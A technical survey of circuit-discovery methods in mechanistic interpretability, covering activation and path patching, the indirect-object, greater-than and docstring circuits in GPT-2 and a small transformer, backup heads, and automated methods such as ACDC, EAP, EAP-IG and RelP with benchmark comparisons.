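A contrast pair consists of two matched prompts that differ only in what should change the answer. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is the altered version. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt reflect that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", only the landmark changes, and patching finds the components that handle the landmark. If the corrupted prompt is an Italian translation of the clean one, patching finds the components that handle the language. Patching does not find components that behave the same way on both prompts, however important they are.

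The Mary sentence contains the names Mary, John and John, in that order, and allows several contrasts. The following table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list of alternatives.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer becomes John, the second name | Where the model represents the answer's identity and position |
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer becomes John, but is still the first name | Where it represents the answer's identity |
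| Mary, John, Alice | No name repeats | Where it detects the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | All names are new and none repeats | All components that the task depends on |

They recommend small changes while searching for components and broad changes when confirming a finished circuit.

An older way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the words. In clean Mary sentences, the heads that copy the answer to the output put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" kept the same attention pattern with the two names exchanged. Adding noise to the second "John" instead made the heads divide their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that normally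 steer this attention brought back the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda tentatively conclude that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information. They recommend replacing words wherever a similar word with the same number of tokens exists.

Replacements can also go wrong. Heimersheim and Janiak swapped "param" for "arg", expecting the two to be equivalent, and got confusing results because their model treats "param" specially.

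### A score for the output

Researchers usually score the output by the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the clean one. Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that it shows what share of the lost performance a patch restores:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

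A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean performance.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. It doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally, since such a head doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. It also suits the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs. A component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit has the same effect on the logit difference whatever the other components do. But its effect on the answer's probability depends on the starting point. The same addition raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, and one of 27% to about 73%.

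Measuring effects in probability can also hide components that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right name's logit, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they used probability. Their corrupted prompts had already reduced the right name's average probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted an effect as a detection only if it lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. That required a drop of about 0.027 here, and patching the missed head lowered the probability by only 0.022.

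The logit difference can be misleading because a corrupted prompt usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, and a patch that only damages the model can lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately. KL divergence registers any change in the output, helpful or harmful, including changes unrelated to the behaviour. Accuracy is the easiest score to understand but the least useful during a search, because a component with a small effect may never change an answer from wrong to right.

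### A replacement for the original activation

The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero. However, zero has no special meaning inside the model, and later layers may depend on the component's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share. In the Mary sentences a name always repeats, so averaging over them would preserve the signal that a name has repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template, so that the word at a given position always had the same grammatical role.

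Resample ablation replaces an activation in the original prompt's run with the corresponding activation from a corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it in most situations because it changes only what differs between the two prompts and tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

### Activation patching in both directions

With these choices made, a researcher can patch components one at a time to see which of them restore the right answer:

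1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one. Let all later layers recompute, and record the new score.
4. Repeat the third step for every component of interest.

Patching every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per contrast pair, or 2,016 to patch each head separately at each of the Mary sentence's fourteen positions. To look for components that break the answer, the researcher copies corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising*, and they call the reverse, copying clean activations into a corrupted run to restore the answer, *denoising*.

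Corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, so the two directions can give different results. If an answer requires the outputs of both head A and head B, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so only corrupting finds the heads. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. Heimersheim and Janiak ran nearly all their experiments in both directions.

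Restoring a component can also bring back an answer when the component does only a small part of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's saved activation is enough to bring back "Prize". That activation already reflects the head's clean output, so the experiment would identify the neuron but miss the head.

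### Path patching

Activation patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it cannot show which connection carried the effect. Head A might influence the output only through head B. Or A might act on the output directly while B merely strengthens the result. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to separate these cases. To test the connection from a sending head to a receiver, such as another head's query or the final logits, they proceed as follows:

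1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one, and save the activations from both.
2. Run it on the original prompt again with the sender's output from the corrupted run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLP layers recompute, and save the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run it on the original prompt a last time, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one and letting everything after it recompute. Compare the score with that of the unpatched model.

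The other heads' outputs are fixed in the second step, so a change in the sender reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. This works for a circuit made of attention heads, but a researcher who is studying the MLP layers, as Hanna and colleagues were, has to control the paths through them too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their version runs the original prompt through the chosen paths and the corrupted prompt through all the others, so it can test a whole circuit at once.

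*The Same But Different* (2024), which compares language models trained in different languages, describes path patching as the most standard technique in the field. It adds that path patching only identifies which heads are important. Researchers still have to work out what each head does.

### Indirect object identification, traced back from the logits

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They made each corrupted prompt by replacing the names with three random ones. They first looked for the heads that directly affect the logits, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. They identify a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

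Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. At the final "to", these *name mover heads* put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the model's vectors for many names and multiplied them by each head's value and output matrices and by the unembedding. For all three heads, the original name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These *negative name mover heads* also attend to names but lower their logits.

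A name mover copies whatever it attends to, so the next step was to find out why it attends to "Mary" and not "John". This depends on the head's query at "to". Wang and colleagues patched the path from every earlier head into the name movers' queries and found that four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a significant effect. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four *S-inhibition heads*, after the subject (S), John.

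The S-inhibition heads attend mainly from "to" to the second "John". Further experiments showed that they pass on two kinds of information, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were different. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

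where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for a reversed one. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. Position matters more than twice as much as identity. It also seems to be relative position, because adding text at the start of the sentences left the logit difference unchanged.

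Wang and colleagues then searched for the heads that supply this information at the second "John". Some, called *duplicate token heads*, attend from there to the first "John". Others attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as *induction heads* do. When a word appears again, induction heads usually help to predict the word that followed it earlier. Here the model uses their output to mark where the repeated name first occurred. Induction heads need earlier heads to record, at each word, what the previous word was. Wang and colleagues found two such *previous token heads*, 2.2 and 4.11, by path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went".

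In plain steps, the circuit works like this:

1. At "went", two previous token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads and four induction heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where.
3. At "to", four S-inhibition heads collect this information from the second "John".
4. Three name movers at "to" use it to avoid "John". They attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

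The circuit has 26 heads, including two negative name movers that counteract the last step and eight backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the other attention heads, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, or 87% of its original value.

If the model uses this algorithm, it should also make errors when "Mary" is repeated too, because detecting repetition no longer separates the two names. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary between the two clauses, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The model then preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the model preferred John only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model depends on repetition, although they concede that someone could have found such examples without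 knowing the circuit.

A single round of ordinary activation patching would have missed much of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers using the logit difference when they changed just the second "John". They found all three with almost every variant they tried when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead. Although they missed heads in the first experiment, every head they did detect belonged to the published circuit.

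Some of the circuit remains unexplained even at the level of heads. Wang and colleagues did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", how the duplicate token heads match one name with another, or how the induction heads produce a position signal.

### Backup heads

Most steps in the circuit involve several similar heads. To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads had made up for the loss.

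They selected eight of these as *backup name mover heads*, using a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight already resemble name movers in the undamaged model. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mostly to "John". The negative name movers also pushed the output away from the right name less strongly, and one of them, 10.7, began to push towards it.

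This compensation, or *self-repair*, affects any method that measures a component's importance by removing it, because an important component can look dispensable if another replaces it. The replacement is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which backup components recovered about 70% of the lost effect, and the remaining loss is large enough for a search to detect the original component.

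Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a different explanation for part of it. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a word when earlier layers already predict that word and it has appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the Mary sentences, the name movers predict "Mary" and 10.7 suppresses it. Removing the name movers leaves 10.7 with little to suppress, so some of the logit difference returns. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10. They also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

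The rest may have no simple explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that how much the model compensates varies widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it makes up for only a little of the loss, and sometimes it performs better after the ablation than before. An average over many prompts hides this variation.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a method to search for backups, which had first been found by accident. They measure how much ablating each head changes the output of the intact model, repeat the measurement with the name movers already removed, and rank the heads by the increase. A backup should have a small effect in the intact model and a large one once the name movers are gone. The ranking separated the eight published backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where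 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of single heads in the intact model cannot always distinguish a completely dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. Their method avoids this problem, but the researcher must already know which primary heads to remove, so it finds the missing part of a circuit only after someone has found the main part.

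### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is a number above 32. They added up the probabilities of all two-digit endings later than the start year and subtracted the probabilities of the other two-digit endings. This difference averaged 81.7% across 10,000 sentences. For the corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 then does so for almost any year, including impossible ones before 1732.

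Path patching from the logits identified mainly the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11. An MLP layer uses only the information at its own position, so attention heads have to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues found seven heads that do this, in layers 5 to 9. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the first fifty years after it. MLP 8 contributes mostly through its effect on the later MLPs.

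To test the circuit, they gave the original sentence to the circuit's paths and the corrupted sentence to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, the difference was −36.6%, meaning the model now favoured impossible years.

No neuron in MLP 10 can perform the comparison alone, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of logits, while the right pattern depends on the start year. The sum of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of greater-than, and adding more neurons makes it sharper.

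How the MLP layers compute this remains unclear. Their inputs represent the years in numerical order, which seems useful for comparing them, but removing the dimensions that carry this order barely affected performance. The probability difference was still 64.7% after removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs. The layers might compare numbers, or they might look up a memorised list of later years for each start year. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between the two.

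The circuit also produces wrong answers. When a sentence gives the year a war ended and the next word should be the year it started, GPT-2 small still predicts a later year, using the same components. A reader could not have predicted this mistake from an explanation that covered only correct answers.

### The docstring circuit

Heimersheim and Janiak studied how a four-layer transformer with no MLP layers completes Python docstrings. A docstring describes a function's arguments, usually in the order the function lists them. If a function lists "load", "size", "files" and "last", and its docstring has already described "load" and "size", the next name should be "files". The model predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

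The model could do this by finding which argument follows "size" in the list, by counting lines, or by excluding names that the docstring has already used. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that it uses the first two methods. To isolate the first, they added extra arguments to the list so that the other methods would give wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell to 56%.

They used three kinds of corrupted prompt, which changed the right answer, the other arguments in the list, or the names already in the docstring. For each kind they patched the residual stream to see where the information was after each layer, then patched individual heads to see which of them had moved it. They found these steps:

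1. In the function's list, heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry "size" forward to the position of "files", which then holds a record of the preceding argument.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 finds "size", the argument described last, and brings it to the final position.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the two copies of "size" to find "files", and copy it to the output.

Head 1.4 therefore has two functions, attending to the preceding few tokens in the list and acting as an induction head in the docstring. Four more heads support these steps. One of them, head 0.4, spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so each token gets less attention as the text gets longer. Head 1.4 uses this decrease to identify the most recent docstring line.

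With every other head ablated by resampling, these eight heads chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Adding three more heads raised the figure to 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%, but this does not make the circuit complete. Some heads reduce the full model's accuracy, and removing two of them raised it to 72%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that a circuit that leaves out harmful heads can match the full model while also missing many helpful ones.

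Heimersheim and Janiak did not find out how head 1.4 switches between its jobs or why the model has more than one method for the same task. They tested whether they had the right heads, but not whether those heads communicate through the connections they proposed.

### From discoveries to test cases

Barez and colleagues list the work on the indirect-object circuit among the studies that extended circuit analysis from image models to language models. Researchers now use this circuit and the greater-than and docstring circuits largely as known answers for testing new methods, including automated searches for the same components. Gong and colleagues used the eight published backup heads in this way. A software library includes the docstring circuit as a reference. According to its documentation page, *Docstring official*, some token positions were unspecified and had to be filled in.

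*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the indirect-object task, but to look for internal signs that GPT-2 small is about to make a mistake. The model answered 79.7% of the prompts in that study correctly, which left enough errors to examine. Wang and colleagues reported a much higher 99.3%, probably because they only required the model to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

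In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small models on the task itself. A model with two layers and one head performed about as well as one with several heads. The task therefore needs far fewer than 26 heads, and GPT-2 small's circuit is probably larger because the model was trained on general text.

The indirect-object circuit has become less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 described the main groups of heads from memory. The model wrongly credited the work of Wang and colleagues to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, and it described the S-inhibition heads as suppressing John's logit, when they mainly redirect the name movers' attention. An agent that reports the right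 heads may therefore have remembered them instead of finding them. The published circuits are also incomplete, so a method that reports an extra head is not necessarily wrong.

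## Searching for the circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit back from the logits by hand, deciding at each stage which paths to patch next. An automatic search replaces those decisions with a fixed rule, but it has many edges to consider. In GPT-2 small, edges run from the embedding and from every earlier head and MLP layer to each later component, with separate edges into each head's query, key and value inputs. There are 32,491 edges in total, with 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits. Patching each edge separately on 1,000 contrast pairs takes more than 32 million runs of the model and doesn't test any combinations of edges.

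### ACDC removes edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The user supplies contrast pairs and a threshold $\tau$, and the algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the complete graph, and sort its components from the logits back to the embedding.
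2. At the first component, take one incoming edge and give it the activation from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the current graph's output. If the change raised it by less than $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

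The edges that still carry clean activations at the end are the circuit. ACDC leaves rejected edges corrupted while it tests the rest. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, patching one head at a time identifies neither, but ACDC discards whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The result can therefore depend on the order of testing, as Conmy and colleagues found on one of their tasks.

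On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit. On the Mary sentences, Conmy and colleagues obtained a circuit containing only heads from the published circuit, but it lacked the negative name movers. When they scored circuits by logit difference, removing those heads improved the score, so ACDC always removed them. With KL divergence, ACDC kept them only at very small thresholds, which also let in many other edges.

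No single setting worked everywhere. KL divergence was the most reliable score overall, but the docstring task needed its own score. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. The published circuits are also imperfect references. Conmy and colleagues expect such circuits, including the 1,041-edge one for the Mary sentences, to contain some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

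### Edge attribution patching estimates every edge at once

ACDC still needs a run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with an approximation that Neel Nanda had proposed under the name *attribution patching*. Let $M(e)$ be the logit difference when an edge carries the activation $e$, everything before it is as on the clean prompt, and everything after it recomputes. Exact patching measures $M(e_{\text{corr}}) - M(e_{\text{clean}})$ by running the model. If $M$ is close to a straight line between the two activations, its slope at the clean one is enough:

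$$M(e_{\text{corr}}) - M(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \nabla M(e_{\text{clean}})$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and it gives the edge a score of activation difference times gradient. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) computes it for the whole model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, and save both sets of activations.
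2. Run one backward pass from the clean logit difference, which gives the gradient at every component's input.
3. For each edge, multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.
4. Average over the contrast pairs and keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

The third step works because a receiver's input is the sum of the outputs that reach it, so all edges into the same input share one gradient. Each contrast pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. ACDC tests each edge only once, so Syed and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe the compute it needs as exponential in the number of components.

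EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates of each edge's effect were poor. In the docstring model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. A rough score can still separate the few edges that matter from the thousands that do not. Syed and colleagues got an even better match by running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept, and they recommend this order.

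### When the gradient is zero

Like a plain gradient for an input, the approximation fails where the output has levelled off. Take an edge with a single number as its activation and let $M(e) = \min(e, 1)$. The clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0. Patching the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0, an effect of $-1$. But the function is flat at 2, so EAP gives

$$(0 - 2) \times 0 = 0$$

and ranks a decisive edge last. Something similar can happen in a real model when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, because the softmax is then almost flat.

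Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations recovers most of the effect. With five equal steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so its average is 0.4 and the score is $-2 \times 0.4 = -0.8$. With 25 steps the score is $-0.96$.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) adds this remedy to EAP and calls the result EAP-IG, after integrated gradients. EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at every component's input. It uses the same activation difference as EAP. Blending also makes KL divergence usable as the score. The divergence between the clean output and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero and plain EAP would score every edge zero.

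They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, ablating everything outside each circuit and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all six, and much better on some. In subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer, which nearly everything later depends on. On the Mary sentences both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits from exact patching passed 80%.

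Hanna and colleagues think EAP-IG found more faithful circuits because it was better at picking out the top 50 or so edges. However, its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact ranking.

### Relevance patching changes the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient instead of averaging it. They borrow from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers, which passes the output back through a network by rules designed to keep the total constant. *Relevance patching* (RelP) has the same steps as attribution patching, with a backward pass that treats some quantities as fixed numbers:

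- in layer normalisation, the divisor;
- in an MLP layer's nonlinear function, the factor by which it multiplies its input;
- in an attention head, the attention weights.

The saturated function shows why this can help. At $e = 2$ the output is 1, so the function has multiplied its input by one half. If we hold that factor fixed, the score is $(0 - 2) \times \tfrac12 = -1$, which equals the true effect. They are equal only because the corrupted activation is zero. With a corrupted activation of 0.5, the true effect is $-0.5$ and the score is $-0.75$, although EAP would still give zero.

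Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of GPT-2 small, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention heads were smaller. Fixing the attention weights may be part of the reason, because it hides any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads in the Mary circuit work. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the rules must be chosen carefully for each type of model, which plain gradients do not require.

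### The same mathematics as input attribution

All these approximations started as ways of scoring inputs. Hanna and colleagues point out that EAP is essentially the same as an earlier method that multiplies the gradient for each word by that word's difference from a baseline.

| Scoring the words of an input | Scoring internal components |
|---|---|
| Gradient times difference from a baseline | EAP |
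| Integrated gradients | EAP-IG |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | RelP |
| Shapley values | Scoring groups of heads |

A circuit search applies the formula to an edge or a head, using the activation from the corrupted prompt as the baseline. For a single contrast pair, the result is a local attribution. Researchers average these attributions over a dataset to describe a behaviour, then check the selected circuit by intervention.

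The check gives circuit researchers an advantage over the data scientists who could not decide between LIME and SHAP. An edge's score estimates how much the output changes when researchers patch that edge, and they can measure that change. If two methods disagree about an edge, researchers can patch it and see which estimate was closer. But the scores don't show what the edge carries or what the receiving component does with it.

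### Scoring heads in groups

Even an exact patch tests a component in only one setting, with all the others intact. Shapley values average over every setting. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and depends on two heads:

| | Loss from corrupting one head | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads are needed | 1 | ½ |
| Either head is enough | 0 | ½ |

Shapley values detect the two interchangeable heads, which patching one head at a time misses. They do not show whether the heads can replace each other or each works only with the other.

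Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, also test groups of heads but report three numbers per head instead of one. They measure a head's gain, which is how much the model's loss falls when the head is added to a group of other heads, for every possible group. The head's *unique* contribution is its smallest gain. Its *redundancy* is its gain when added to no other heads minus its smallest gain, and its *synergy* is its largest gain minus its gain when added to no other heads. In the example, each head has a synergy of 1 if both are needed and a redundancy of 1 if either is enough.

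Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, testing all 1,024 subsets. The scores separated redundant backup heads from pairs of heads that work together. Head 9.6, one of the name movers, had a negative unique contribution, meaning that it made the prediction worse when added to the least favourable group, although it helped in others. Testing every subset is infeasible for the whole model, since its 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. They propose sampling for larger problems, but a sample may miss the group in which a head contributes least.

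*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) splits the patching score of each head in the same circuit into the head's own effect and its interaction with the rest of the model. Grouping heads by the sizes and signs of these two parts separated backup heads, harmful heads and heads that matter only in certain contexts. Ranking heads by their own effects alone excluded the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, even though the name movers do not work without them.

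### The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

New search methods usually came with their own tasks and scores, which made them hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test with fixed contrast pairs. Its circuit track has four tasks: the indirect-object sentences, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones (Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1) with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-2 small is tested only on the indirect-object task, because it answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly.

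For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and compute the faithfulness of each:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. Plotting $f$ against circuit size gives two measurements. The area under the curve (CPR) rewards circuits that perform the task well, even better than the full model. The area between the curve and the line $f = 1$ (CMD) measures distance from the full model, so it penalises a circuit for leaving out harmful heads. Both measurements use all ten circuit sizes, so no method gains from a lucky threshold.

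The table gives some of the CMD scores, where 0 is best. The last column instead uses a model trained to contain a known circuit. It shows how well each method's scores separate the edges in that circuit from the others, where 1 is best.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen | Harder science questions, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
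| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

EAP-IG did best on average by both CPR and CMD. The other methods were plain EAP, a slower variant of EAP-IG that blends internal activations instead of embeddings, and a method that trains a mask to switch edges off while preserving the output. Plain EAP did slightly better on the harder science questions, so extra gradient steps do not always help. The comparison did not include ACDC.

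Exact edge patching did best on GPT-2 small, but it did poorly on Qwen and worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the poor results. They also note that it measures the effect of removing one edge, whereas isolating a circuit means removing thousands at once. An approximation can therefore produce a better circuit than the exact measurement.

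### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the approximation goes wrong. Write $\delta$ for the change in a component's activation and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The first-order estimate leaves out

$$\tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

plus a remainder that shrinks with the cube of $\delta$. The curvature in $H$ comes mostly from the layers after the component. In three families of models it was between 2 and 66 times the curvature of the component's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Corrections that use only the local curvature therefore made the estimates worse.

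Computing $H$ in full would take far too much computation, but a second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ directly. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. They propose estimating every component with attribution patching, then correcting only those with a high reliability score. In one test this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

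Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is one that they flagged. By exact patching it is the seventh most important head for the indirect-object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, although Wang and colleagues classed it as a previous token head.)

A single correction assumes that the curvature stays roughly constant over the whole change, which it may not. On the saturated function, the second derivative at $e = 2$ is also zero, so the correction adds nothing. Zhang and Wang therefore also tried splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one. The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

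| Model and task | No correction | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Integrated gradients did about as well as five steps with the same amount of compute on most of the smaller models. Neither version of the correction reduced the error much on the factual task.

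### How much circuits change with the data

If scores differ from prompt to prompt, a more accurate score for each prompt would not make the circuit stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its mean for exact patching and often larger than the mean for EAP.

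They then ran the whole EAP-IG search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts with replacement, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either. Circuits from newly generated datasets shared 79%. Surprisingly, fresh data changed the circuit less than resampling did, possibly because a resample repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals, so it contains less variety.

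Changing the settings had a larger effect. In one Llama model, some pairs of settings gave indirect-object circuits that shared less than 10% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the variants isolate different artefacts of noisy scores. But those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, so their overlap was bound to be erratic. None of them gave the full model's answer on more than 31% of the prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the behaviour. The resampling result is more serious. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if resampled versions share at least 80% of their edges on average.

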